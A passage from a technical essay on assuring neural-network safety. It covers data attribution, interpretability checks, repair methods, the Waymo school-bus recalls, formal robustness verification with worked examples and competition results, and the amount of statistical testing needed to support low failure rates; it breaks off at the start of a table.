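Random variation in training complicates this test. If the random seed changes the output as much as the choice of images does, even perfect predictions have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the results of single training runs. Researchers can average over several runs per subset, which takes a lot of compute, or correct the score for the noise, as *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) proposes.

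*MAGIC* (2025) introduced a method that works back through every step of training, rather than looking only at the final weights, to calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in how much each training example counts. When the researchers removed 1% of the data, the method scored close to 1.0, while the older methods in the comparison often stayed below 0.4. The score fell when they removed 20%, because the method extrapolates in a straight line from the full dataset.

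This method explains one particular network, with its own starting weights and order of data, which is what an accident investigator wants. However, it needs a complete record of the training run, so it depends on the learning configuration that Aravantinos and Diehl want developers to keep. Each wrong output also needs its own calculation, which takes an amount of computation comparable to training the network, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights lead to small, regular changes in the result. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe, so a team would have to check them by retraining before relying on them.

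The evidence is less clear for language models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a formula that search engines use to match keywords, beats gradient-based attribution on some benchmarks and loses on others. It also identifies redundant data as a cause of poor attribution. If 300 images have the same labelling mistake, removing one changes almost nothing, because 299 remain. Most methods add up the effects of single removals, so they can badly underestimate the effect of removing all 300.

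Attribution is also of little use when the cause is missing data, because it can only rank images already in the training set. A variant of the influence function estimates the effect of adding an image, but someone must first suspect what is missing, such as people bending over prams, and find an image of it.

### Looking inside the network

Other methods search the network's computation for the cause. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how strongly the output depends on it, which can reveal a spurious feature. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found that an older, non-deep image classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag in the corner of many horse pictures. The map suggested this cause, and they confirmed it by pasting the tag onto a picture of a car, which the classifier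 then labelled as a horse.

Some saliency maps look convincing but do not depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. A map that explains the network's decision should change drastically when the weights are replaced. Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed this test, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. They mostly traced the edges in the picture, and people find edges around an object a plausible explanation. A map that passes the test can still be wrong, because it may depend on the weights but highlight the wrong pixels.

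Circuit tracing aims to recover the intermediate steps of a network's computation. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic replaced parts of a language model with a second network built from "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They then graphed how the features affect each other and the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how a model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model's answer changed to Sacramento.

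Such an experiment comes close to following a value through ordinary code, but it often fails. The replacement network gave the same output as the original in about half of the cases, and the researchers found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they believed they had captured only a small part of the mechanism. These figures come from language models and are weak evidence about a pedestrian detector, but a method that explains a quarter of cases cannot yet be a routine step in an accident investigation.

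### Repair without a diagnosis

Engineers can try to repair a network without knowing the cause. The usual way is to collect more images like the one that failed and train again. The overall score can then hide new mistakes. Suppose that the old network gets 500 of 10,000 test images wrong and the new one 400. The new network may have corrected 250 images and broken 150 that the old one got right:

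change in errors = newly wrong − newly right = 150 − 250 = −100.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) call the newly wrong cases negative flips and train networks to produce fewer of them. In this example there could be anywhere from 0 to 400 negative flips, and only an image-by-image comparison reveals the number. For a safety assessor, 150 new failures matter even if the total has fallen, particularly if the new failures involve children and the corrected ones involved traffic cones.

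Weight editing changes a few weights directly. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) located the layers of a language model that seemed to store a fact and altered one of them to replace that fact. Before an edit, the model preferred the right answer for about 78% of related facts that the edit was not supposed to change. After the edit, it did so for about 75%, compared with about 40% when the researchers inserted the new fact by ordinary further training. However, a successful edit does not confirm that the fact was stored in the edited layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where a fact seemed to be stored did not predict which layer was best to edit.

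Provable repair guarantees correct outputs for a given list of inputs. The method in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) keeps a copy of the original network to decide which branch each ReLU takes, and changes the weights of a single layer in a second copy. With the branches fixed, the output depends linearly on these weights, so a standard optimisation program can find the smallest change that corrects every listed input, or show that no such change to this layer exists. For networks with ReLUs, the list can include whole regions of inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover other inputs, so Sotoudeh and Thakur test how many of them the repair breaks. As with retraining, test results from before the repair no longer apply.

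### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with flashing red lights to let children on or off, although Texas law requires drivers to stop. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October, and in December Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles.

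Waymo described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to notify the regulator of a defect. Waymo's software already had a function to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release on 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, it sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. Waymo's engineers identified this in October while analysing a rise in such events. The company updated all the vehicles between 5 and 17 November so that moving out of the way no longer took precedence over waiting for the bus.

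A change to one function exposed a fault in how it worked with another, in situations that the earlier release had apparently handled. Waymo traced the cause to software functions and their priorities, not to weights or training data. It does not state whether the prediction method was a neural network. It may not have needed to trace the cause further, because Waymo could repair the fault by changing which function took precedence.

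According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the Austin school district counted five more violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November announcing the fix. Some of those may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but that cannot explain the violations of 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January listed in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). These later violations also came after Waymo spent four hours in early December testing two cars with seven of the district's buses.

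The January incident had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a car that stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, also passed the bus. The board has not given a probable cause or explained why the software needed the assistant's help or why the assistant answered incorrectly.

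| Incidents | Cause identified so far | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 12 citations, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | New prediction method triggered the rule against blocking priority vehicles | Interaction of software functions |
| 12 January 2026 | Wrong answer from a remote assistant; probable cause still open in March 2026 | Human assistance and its link to the software |
| Other incidents after the update | Not established | Unknown |

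In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but part of that period fell in the summer holidays, and the lack of citations does not show what caused the earlier incidents.

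### What an unknown cause costs

The engineer could list every input affected by the mistyped sign in the spoiler function. For the first group of bus incidents, Waymo could at least name the affected releases and the decision that went wrong. For the later ones, outsiders have had to rely on cameras. All 519 of Austin's buses have them, but many other places have no such cameras, so Koopman suspects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recorded cases are only a small part of the total. NHTSA also considered other similar incidents highly likely because the fleet was driving two million miles a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

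Until the cause of a fault is known, engineers cannot tell which other inputs are affected, so any precaution has to cover far more situations than the fault does. The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, more than eight hours a day, and Waymo refused. But after its cars had trouble with construction zones, Waymo did restrict freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes, and began to resume it on 25 June, according to a recall report from NHTSA (2026). In November, California banned the cars from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reported that it was still working on a remedy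 for cars that enter closed lanes.

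## What does robustness mean as a number, and what can be proved about it?

After a failure, engineers usually cannot list the other inputs on which a network would go wrong. Before release, they can use formal verification to try to prove that the network behaves correctly for every input in a stated set. For a network that processes images, the set is usually a small neighbourhood around one image, and a successful proof shows that the network is robust there.

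### Local robustness

To put a number on robustness, engineers choose an input x₀, a way of measuring distance and a radius ε. A classifier *f* is locally robust at x₀ if

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

The choice of distance matters as much as the radius. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest change in any pixel value. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ radius of 2/255 lets every value move by two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, a change people can hardly see. An L2 radius of 0.64 lets one value move through 64% of its range if the others stay fixed. If all the values move equally, the same radius allows each to move about three steps in a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, but only a tenth of a step in one of 1280 × 720.

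A network can be locally robust and still wrong. A detector that misses a pedestrian in an image, and in every slightly altered version of it, is locally robust at that image. Researchers therefore often report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly along with every altered version within a chosen radius. A robust accuracy of 70% means little unless the distance measure and the radius are stated with it.

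### Attacks and proofs

Engineers can only bound robust accuracy from above and below, because there are too many altered images to try them all. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can move by up to two steps in either direction, there are about 10²¹⁴⁷ versions of the image.

An attack gives the upper bound. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within the radius. It then repeatedly moves the pixel values in the direction that increases the loss and pulls back any that leave the permitted range. The share of images that the network still classifies correctly is its accuracy under attack. A better attack might cause more misclassifications, so Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) conclude in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that attacks cannot directly certify a network.

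A verifier gives the lower bound. It is a program that tries to prove that no counterexample exists within the radius. The share of images for which it succeeds is the verified robust accuracy. The true value may be higher, because the verifier can run out of time on an image that is in fact safe:

verified robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two networks that classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The L∞ radius is 2/255, and the verifier had 1,000 seconds per image. The last column counts the undecided images as proved, which gives the highest possible value.

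| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Proved robust | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The wider network has lower verified accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so it could be the more robust of the two. Verified accuracy partly measures how easy a network is to verify. Both networks were also trained to be verifiable, which lowers accuracy. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these images correctly, but at a radius of 8/255, a network of the standard width classified only 57.19% of the unaltered images correctly, and the verifier proved it robust on 35.49% of them.

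Accuracy under attack can greatly overstate robustness. One set of 60 problems in the competition contains counterexamples that its designers made hard for PGD to find. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches with PGD, found none of them, while the best verifier found 45. These purpose-built problems do not show how often PGD fails on ordinary networks.

### A proof with two neurons

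A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is small enough to verify by hand:

h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

At the input (0.8, 0.3), h₁ is 0.5, h₂ is 0.1 and *y* is 0.4. Suppose *y* must be at least 0.1 even if each input changes by up to 0.1, which means for any x₁ between 0.7 and 0.9 and any x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, pushes these ranges through the network one layer at a time. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does h₁. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3. The lowest possible *y* appears to be 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so the proof fails.

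The network is nevertheless safe. The lowest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.7 and the highest h₂ requires x₁ = 0.9, and x₁ cannot be both. Interval bounds don't capture this dependence because they keep only a range for each neuron. *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) describes the general problem. If a set covers all possible outputs and every point in it is safe, the network is safe. If the set includes an unsafe point, the result is inconclusive because the network may never produce that output.

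Linear bound propagation preserves some of the connection by bounding each neuron with a formula in the inputs. Between −0.1 and 0.3, the ReLU curve lies on or below the straight line that joins its two end points, so

h₂ ≤ 0.75 × (x₁ + x₂ − 0.9).

Since x₁ − x₂ is always positive here, h₁ equals x₁ − x₂, and therefore

y ≥ 0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂ + 0.675.

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4, where it is 0.15. This is enough for the proof.

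An exact answer requires considering separately the cases where h₂ is inactive and active. If it is inactive, *y* equals x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.3. If it is active, *y* equals (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. The minimum of *y* is therefore 0.2, reached when x₂ is 0.4.

| Method | Lower bound on *y* | Proves that *y* is at least 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.0 | No |
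| Linear bounds | 0.15 | Yes |
| Splitting on h₂ | 0.2 (exact) | Yes |

### Branch and bound

Verifiers for larger networks combine these steps in a procedure called branch and bound. They compute bounds for the whole neighbourhood and stop if the bounds prove the property. Otherwise they split the problem, on a neuron or by dividing the range of an input, and compute tighter bounds for each part. They drop the parts they have proved and split the rest again until every part is proved, they find a counterexample or time runs out.

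Only neurons that can be either active or inactive within the neighbourhood need splitting. In the example, h₁ is always active, so only h₂ needs a split. But with *n* neurons to split, there can be 2ⁿ cases, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on exact methods.

A cleverer algorithm probably cannot avoid this growth in every case. *Reluplex* (2017) proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast method for every network would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of them. One of these problems, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU neuron that computes relu(c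 − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network can contain one such neuron per clause, plus others that reject values between 0 and 1. Deciding whether any input makes this network signal "all clauses true" then solves the 3-SAT problem.

This result is about the hardest cases, and many practical cases are easier. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

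Reluplex also gave engineers a practical method. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints, and initially ignores the rule that relates each ReLU's output to its input. It then repairs violations and splits on a neuron only when necessary. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the method as sound and complete, meaning that its answers are correct and that it reaches one given enough time. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

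### The ACAS Xu proofs

The main test case for Reluplex was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and scores each of five turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

With inputs like these, engineers can state requirements for a whole class of encounters, for example that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof then covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated ranges, not just inputs close to one recorded encounter. With only five inputs, engineers could instead check exhaustively with a lookup table.

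Researchers wrote ten such properties. They checked four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. In the original experiments, a problem took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property holds in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

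A counterexample does not necessarily mean that the aircraft is in danger, because the property may be stricter than safety requires. But it gives engineers an exact input to examine, which a statistical score rarely does. Each proof covers only a single advisory. To prove that a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart, a verifier also needs a model of how both aircraft move after each one.

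### What verifiers could do in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 sets of problems in the competition's regular track. The 2026 competition had 24. Its winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on seven of the sets.

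| Problems | Size of network | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 parameters | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million parameters | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
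| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Object detection | Simplified YOLOv2, images of 52 × 52 pixels | 5 min on average | 66 | 0 | 6 |

The overall rate of 93.8% is not the chance that a verifier will succeed on a new network. Almost a third of the problems involve the small sentence classifiers, and without those problems the rate is 90.9%. The people who proposed the image problems also removed many that were too easy.

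A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. A small disturbance leaves most neurons on the same branch, so the verifier has few cases to split. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, but their layers multiply computed values together and are harder to bound. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this set, made the networks relatively shallow and narrow because vision transformers are difficult to verify.

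The traffic-sign networks show that a network can be accurate without being robust. The most accurate of the three classified 96.45% of German test images correctly, yet no tool proved a robustness property for any of them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties. The result may not hold for other designs, because the properties come from only nine images, each with five radii, and most layers of the networks use only the weights +1 and −1.

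The object-detection set is closest to the pedestrian detector. A proof for this set shows that at least one box still contains the right kind of object, with enough confidence, after any permitted change to the pixels. This required replacing most of the original network with a much smaller one and shrinking the images to 52 × 52 pixels. At that size, a distant pedestrian might be only two or three pixels high.

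### Whether to trust the verifier

Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955, largely because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples.

A wrong proof is more dangerous than a wrong counterexample, because running the network easily exposes a wrong counterexample, while a wrong proof comes to light only if somebody else finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported 123. Nobody refuted the other 77, but the people who proposed the set had already removed the images on which an attack succeeded, so errors would be unlikely to show. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other sets. As a longer-term goal, the organisers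 want tools to supply proofs that a separate, simpler program can check.

Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the installed network rounds after almost every operation. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both counted as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the constraints exactly. If its output satisfies them only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to overrule a claimed proof.

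Engineers can guard against rounding errors by requiring a margin between the proven bound and the value they need. In the two-neuron example, *y* is at least 0.2 and needs to be only 0.1, so rounding errors in the seventh decimal place do not matter. They might matter if the proven lower bound were exactly 0.1. Some tools also include rounding in their bounds. PyRAT, which came third, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

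### Randomized smoothing

Branch and bound has to analyse every layer, which becomes expensive in large networks. Randomized smoothing requires only the outputs of a network and works for any size. It turns the classifier *f* into a new classifier *g*. To classify an image, *g* adds random, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, runs *f* on many noisy copies and returns the most frequent class. If *f* gives this class with a probability of at least *p*, and *p* is above one half, the answer of *g* cannot change within an L2 radius of

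R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and changing the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, all the copies in other classes lie in the direction of the change, beyond a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the cloud's centre. The majority can change only once the image has moved this distance, 0.64, because half of the cloud then lies beyond the boundary.

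Nobody knows *p* exactly, so the program estimates a lower bound from a sample, with a stated confidence such as 99.9%. If all 66 copies in a sample get the same class, the lower bound is 0.9, because a class with a probability below 0.9 would come up 66 times in a row less than 0.1% of the time. At this confidence, unlucky samples could give up to about ten in 10,000 images a radius that is too large. The 99.9% confidence does not mean that the network detects 99.9% of pedestrians, or that the most frequent class is correct.

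More samples increase the radius only slowly. Even if *f* gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the radius is about 1.9. The guarantee applies to *g*, so a car would have to run the network many times on every camera image. And *f* has to recognise pedestrians in very noisy images, because a standard deviation of 0.5 is half the full range of a pixel value.

Anderson and Sojoudi consider random disturbances more realistic than the worst case in many applications. They define a probabilistic robustness level as the highest safety margin that the output reaches with a chosen probability under such disturbances. In the two-neuron example, if both inputs vary uniformly within their ranges, *y* is at least 0.25 in 87.5% of cases, although its minimum is 0.2. Their method estimates this margin from samples and works for networks of any structure. But the result depends on the assumed distribution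 of disturbances, and estimating the probability of failure in use also requires the operational profile.

### What lies outside the radius

Fog can change pixel values by 100 steps or more, far beyond a radius of two steps. Increasing the radius does not solve this, because at an L∞ radius of 128 steps, the neighbourhood of every image contains the same uniformly grey image. A classifier can give this grey image only one label, so it cannot be robust at that radius for both an image of a pedestrian and an image of an empty road.

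Local robustness is the wrong property when a new object enters the scene, because it requires the output to stay the same. When a child steps out from behind a parked van, only some of the pixels change, but the correct output changes too. Engineers would have to prove that the network detects every child who could appear, which requires a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and nobody has written one.

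Without this definition, engineers can prove only that the output stays the same around images that people have already labelled. A test set of 10,000 images gives at most 10,000 small neighbourhoods, and the next image from the camera will almost certainly lie outside all of them. Verified robust accuracy is therefore a statistic about a sample of images. Each proof is certain, but engineers have to infer from that sample how the network will perform on new images, as they do with ordinary test accuracy.

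Proofs can cover more properties when the inputs have a known physical meaning. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. Some of the properties require the estimate to move in a particular direction when certain readings change. Engineers can specify this without defining the correct estimate. Several tools solved all 62 problems, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17.

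For images, researchers can replace the pixel radius with a model of a physical disturbance. The MetaRoom problems test whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves. Verifiers proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. By comparison, a car at 50 km/h travels about 46 centimetres between frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera. Another set uses a second network to generate sheared versions of handwritten digits. Verifiers proved 64 of its 72 properties, but each proof covers only the distortions that the second network can produce. The usefulness of a proof about fog would similarly depend on how realistic the fog model was.

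### Testing with natural corruptions

Engineers mostly rely on tests to measure robustness to weather and camera faults. The best-known benchmark, ImageNet-C, takes the ImageNet validation images and applies 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow, motion blur and image compression, at five levels of severity. The result is an average error rate. Often, the error for each corruption is first divided by an older network's error for the same corruption, so that harder corruptions do not dominate the average.

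An average error rate is a poor basis for a safety decision. A network with an error rate of 10% on each of 14 corruptions and 80% in fog averages only 14.7%. Assessors need the results for each corruption and severity, and need to know which of these occur in the operational design domain. The fog is also artificial. A program adds it to a photograph taken in clear weather, so the image lacks other effects of real fog, such as wet roads and headlights switched on during the day.

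Testing on data from another source can reveal differences that testers did not think to simulate. The traffic-sign network classified 96.45% of the German images correctly, but only 88.17% of the Belgian images and 81.50% of the Chinese ones, even though the researchers had kept only the types of sign that also occur in the German set. Nobody could have predicted this drop from a pixel radius around the German images.

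### Robustness requirements for a helicopter

In aviation projects, "robustness" can mean something quite different from a radius around an image. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Helicopters have no sensor for their weight, so operators add up cautious estimates for the fuel, passengers and cargo. The network estimates take-off weight from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each recorded 25 times at half-second intervals. The developers assume software level C.

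| Requirement | What it demands | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Average error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight | 1.9% on separate test data |
| Stability | Output changes by less than 0.001 of its range when every input changes by the smallest step the computer can represent | Statistical tests on sampled inputs |
| Robustness | No value inside the network or at its output leaves its specified range, for any permitted input | Proof with interval bounds |
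| Replication | The installed network gives exactly the same output as the trained one | Comparison on the test data |

The robustness requirement prevents numerical overflow, in which a number becomes too large for the computer to store. It does not limit how far the estimate moves when a speed sensor is slightly wrong. But the proof covers every permitted combination of the 350 input values, whereas a proof of local robustness covers only inputs close to a given one. Loose interval bounds are enough here because the developers only need to know that the numbers stay within generous limits.

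The developers also changed the network to make the proof possible. The original design fed ReLU outputs back into the network at each time step, so the values had no upper limit. The developers replaced the ReLUs with functions that clip values to between 0 and 1. This can reduce accuracy, in which case they train the network further. They also limit the total size of the weights and require the calculation to stay within range for any weights within this limit, so they can retrain the network without changing the code.

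The replication requirement connects the test results to the computer in the helicopter. The developers compared the outputs of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format with those of the trained network, and eight were identical. The ninth used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step and rounds once instead of twice. When they switched this instruction off, the outputs matched.

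The stability requirement applies to every possible input, but the evidence for it comes from samples. The developers calculated an upper limit for the change in output with 99% confidence, and it was below 0.001 for both number formats they assessed. This is good evidence that rounding rarely matters, but no one has proved that rare inputs cannot exceed the limit.

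## How much testing does a claimed failure rate require?

The helicopter developers used samples to bound the effect of rounding. Engineers can bound a failure rate in a similar way, by running a system on inputs like those it will meet in service and counting the failures. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a thousand takes a few thousand tests, but the rates that aviation requires are too low to demonstrate this way.

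### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a network fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the result of one trial does not affect the next. It passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the network has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 trials, so a clean record of that length proves little. It has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000. After 3,000 passes, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000. The general rule comes from setting the chance of a clean record to 5%:

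(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. The 95% means that a network with failure probability *p* or higher would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular network meets the target, which also depends on what the engineers knew about it beforehand.

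The rule applies to operating hours as well as trials. To show that a system fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, engineers need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 34 years to log that many hours.

If the system fails once during the test, the engineers need a longer test to support the same claimed failure rate. With *m* = *np* failures expected, the probability of seeing at most one is e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is about 4.7.

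| Failures during the test | Trials needed for 95% confidence | Time needed for 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 340,000 years |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 540,000 years |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 720,000 years |
| 3 | 7.8/p | 880,000 years |

Engineers have to choose a row of the table before testing starts. If they plan for no failures but extend the test to 4.7/*p* when one occurs, the chance that a system with failure probability *p* passes rises from 5% to 7.6%. If they repair the fault, they also cannot count the hours tested before the repair, because those hours tested a different system.

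A system that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail the test. A system with half the target failure rate still has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3/*p* trials, and one with a tenth of the target rate has a 26% chance.

### Two arguments from 1993

Two papers from 1993 examined whether engineers could avoid such long tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the times between failures as programmers remove faults. Butler and Finelli found that these models also need far too much testing to establish such low failure rates.

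Butler and Finelli also considered running separately written versions of a program side by side. If two versions each fail once in about 32,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10⁹ hours. Testing each version would take only 11 years. But to check that the versions fail independently at this level, engineers would have to observe how often they fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

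In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini examined how much confidence a record without failures justifies. If an assessor initially considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, then after *n* trials without a failure, the probability of passing another *n* is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give roughly even odds of another thousand, but very little evidence about a billion. Littlewood and Strigini accept that proofs, good development practice and experience with similar systems can justify more confidence, but not enough to support a claim about a billion hours.

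Both papers claim only that nobody can demonstrate this reliability in advance by these means, not that software cannot achieve it. Faster computers would not solve this problem for neural networks, because somebody would still have to record the test images and establish the correct output for each one. A camera that takes 30 images per second produces about 3 × 10¹⁴ images in 3 billion hours, which is about 340,000 years of traffic.

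Testing is much more useful for modest failure-rate targets. An emergency function that may fail once in 10,000 demands needs to pass about 30,000 tests, which is feasible if each test is short and realistic.

### The distance needed for road deaths

The American research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. The American traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

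The blog Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. The blog gives figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, so counting crashes raises the required distance by about 9%, to 300 million miles.

Showing that a fleet is slightly better than human drivers takes much longer. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND's estimate for a 20% improvement was 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better fleet about 44. With fewer deaths, chance could easily explain the difference. The paper criticises RAND and two companies for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy matters for a fleet with two or three fatal crashes but hardly affects the result for one with 44.

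### The record of driverless cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in RAND's example. The company compares its crashes with those of all human drivers in the same cities. It uses police records, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and percentages, so some are approximate.

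| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
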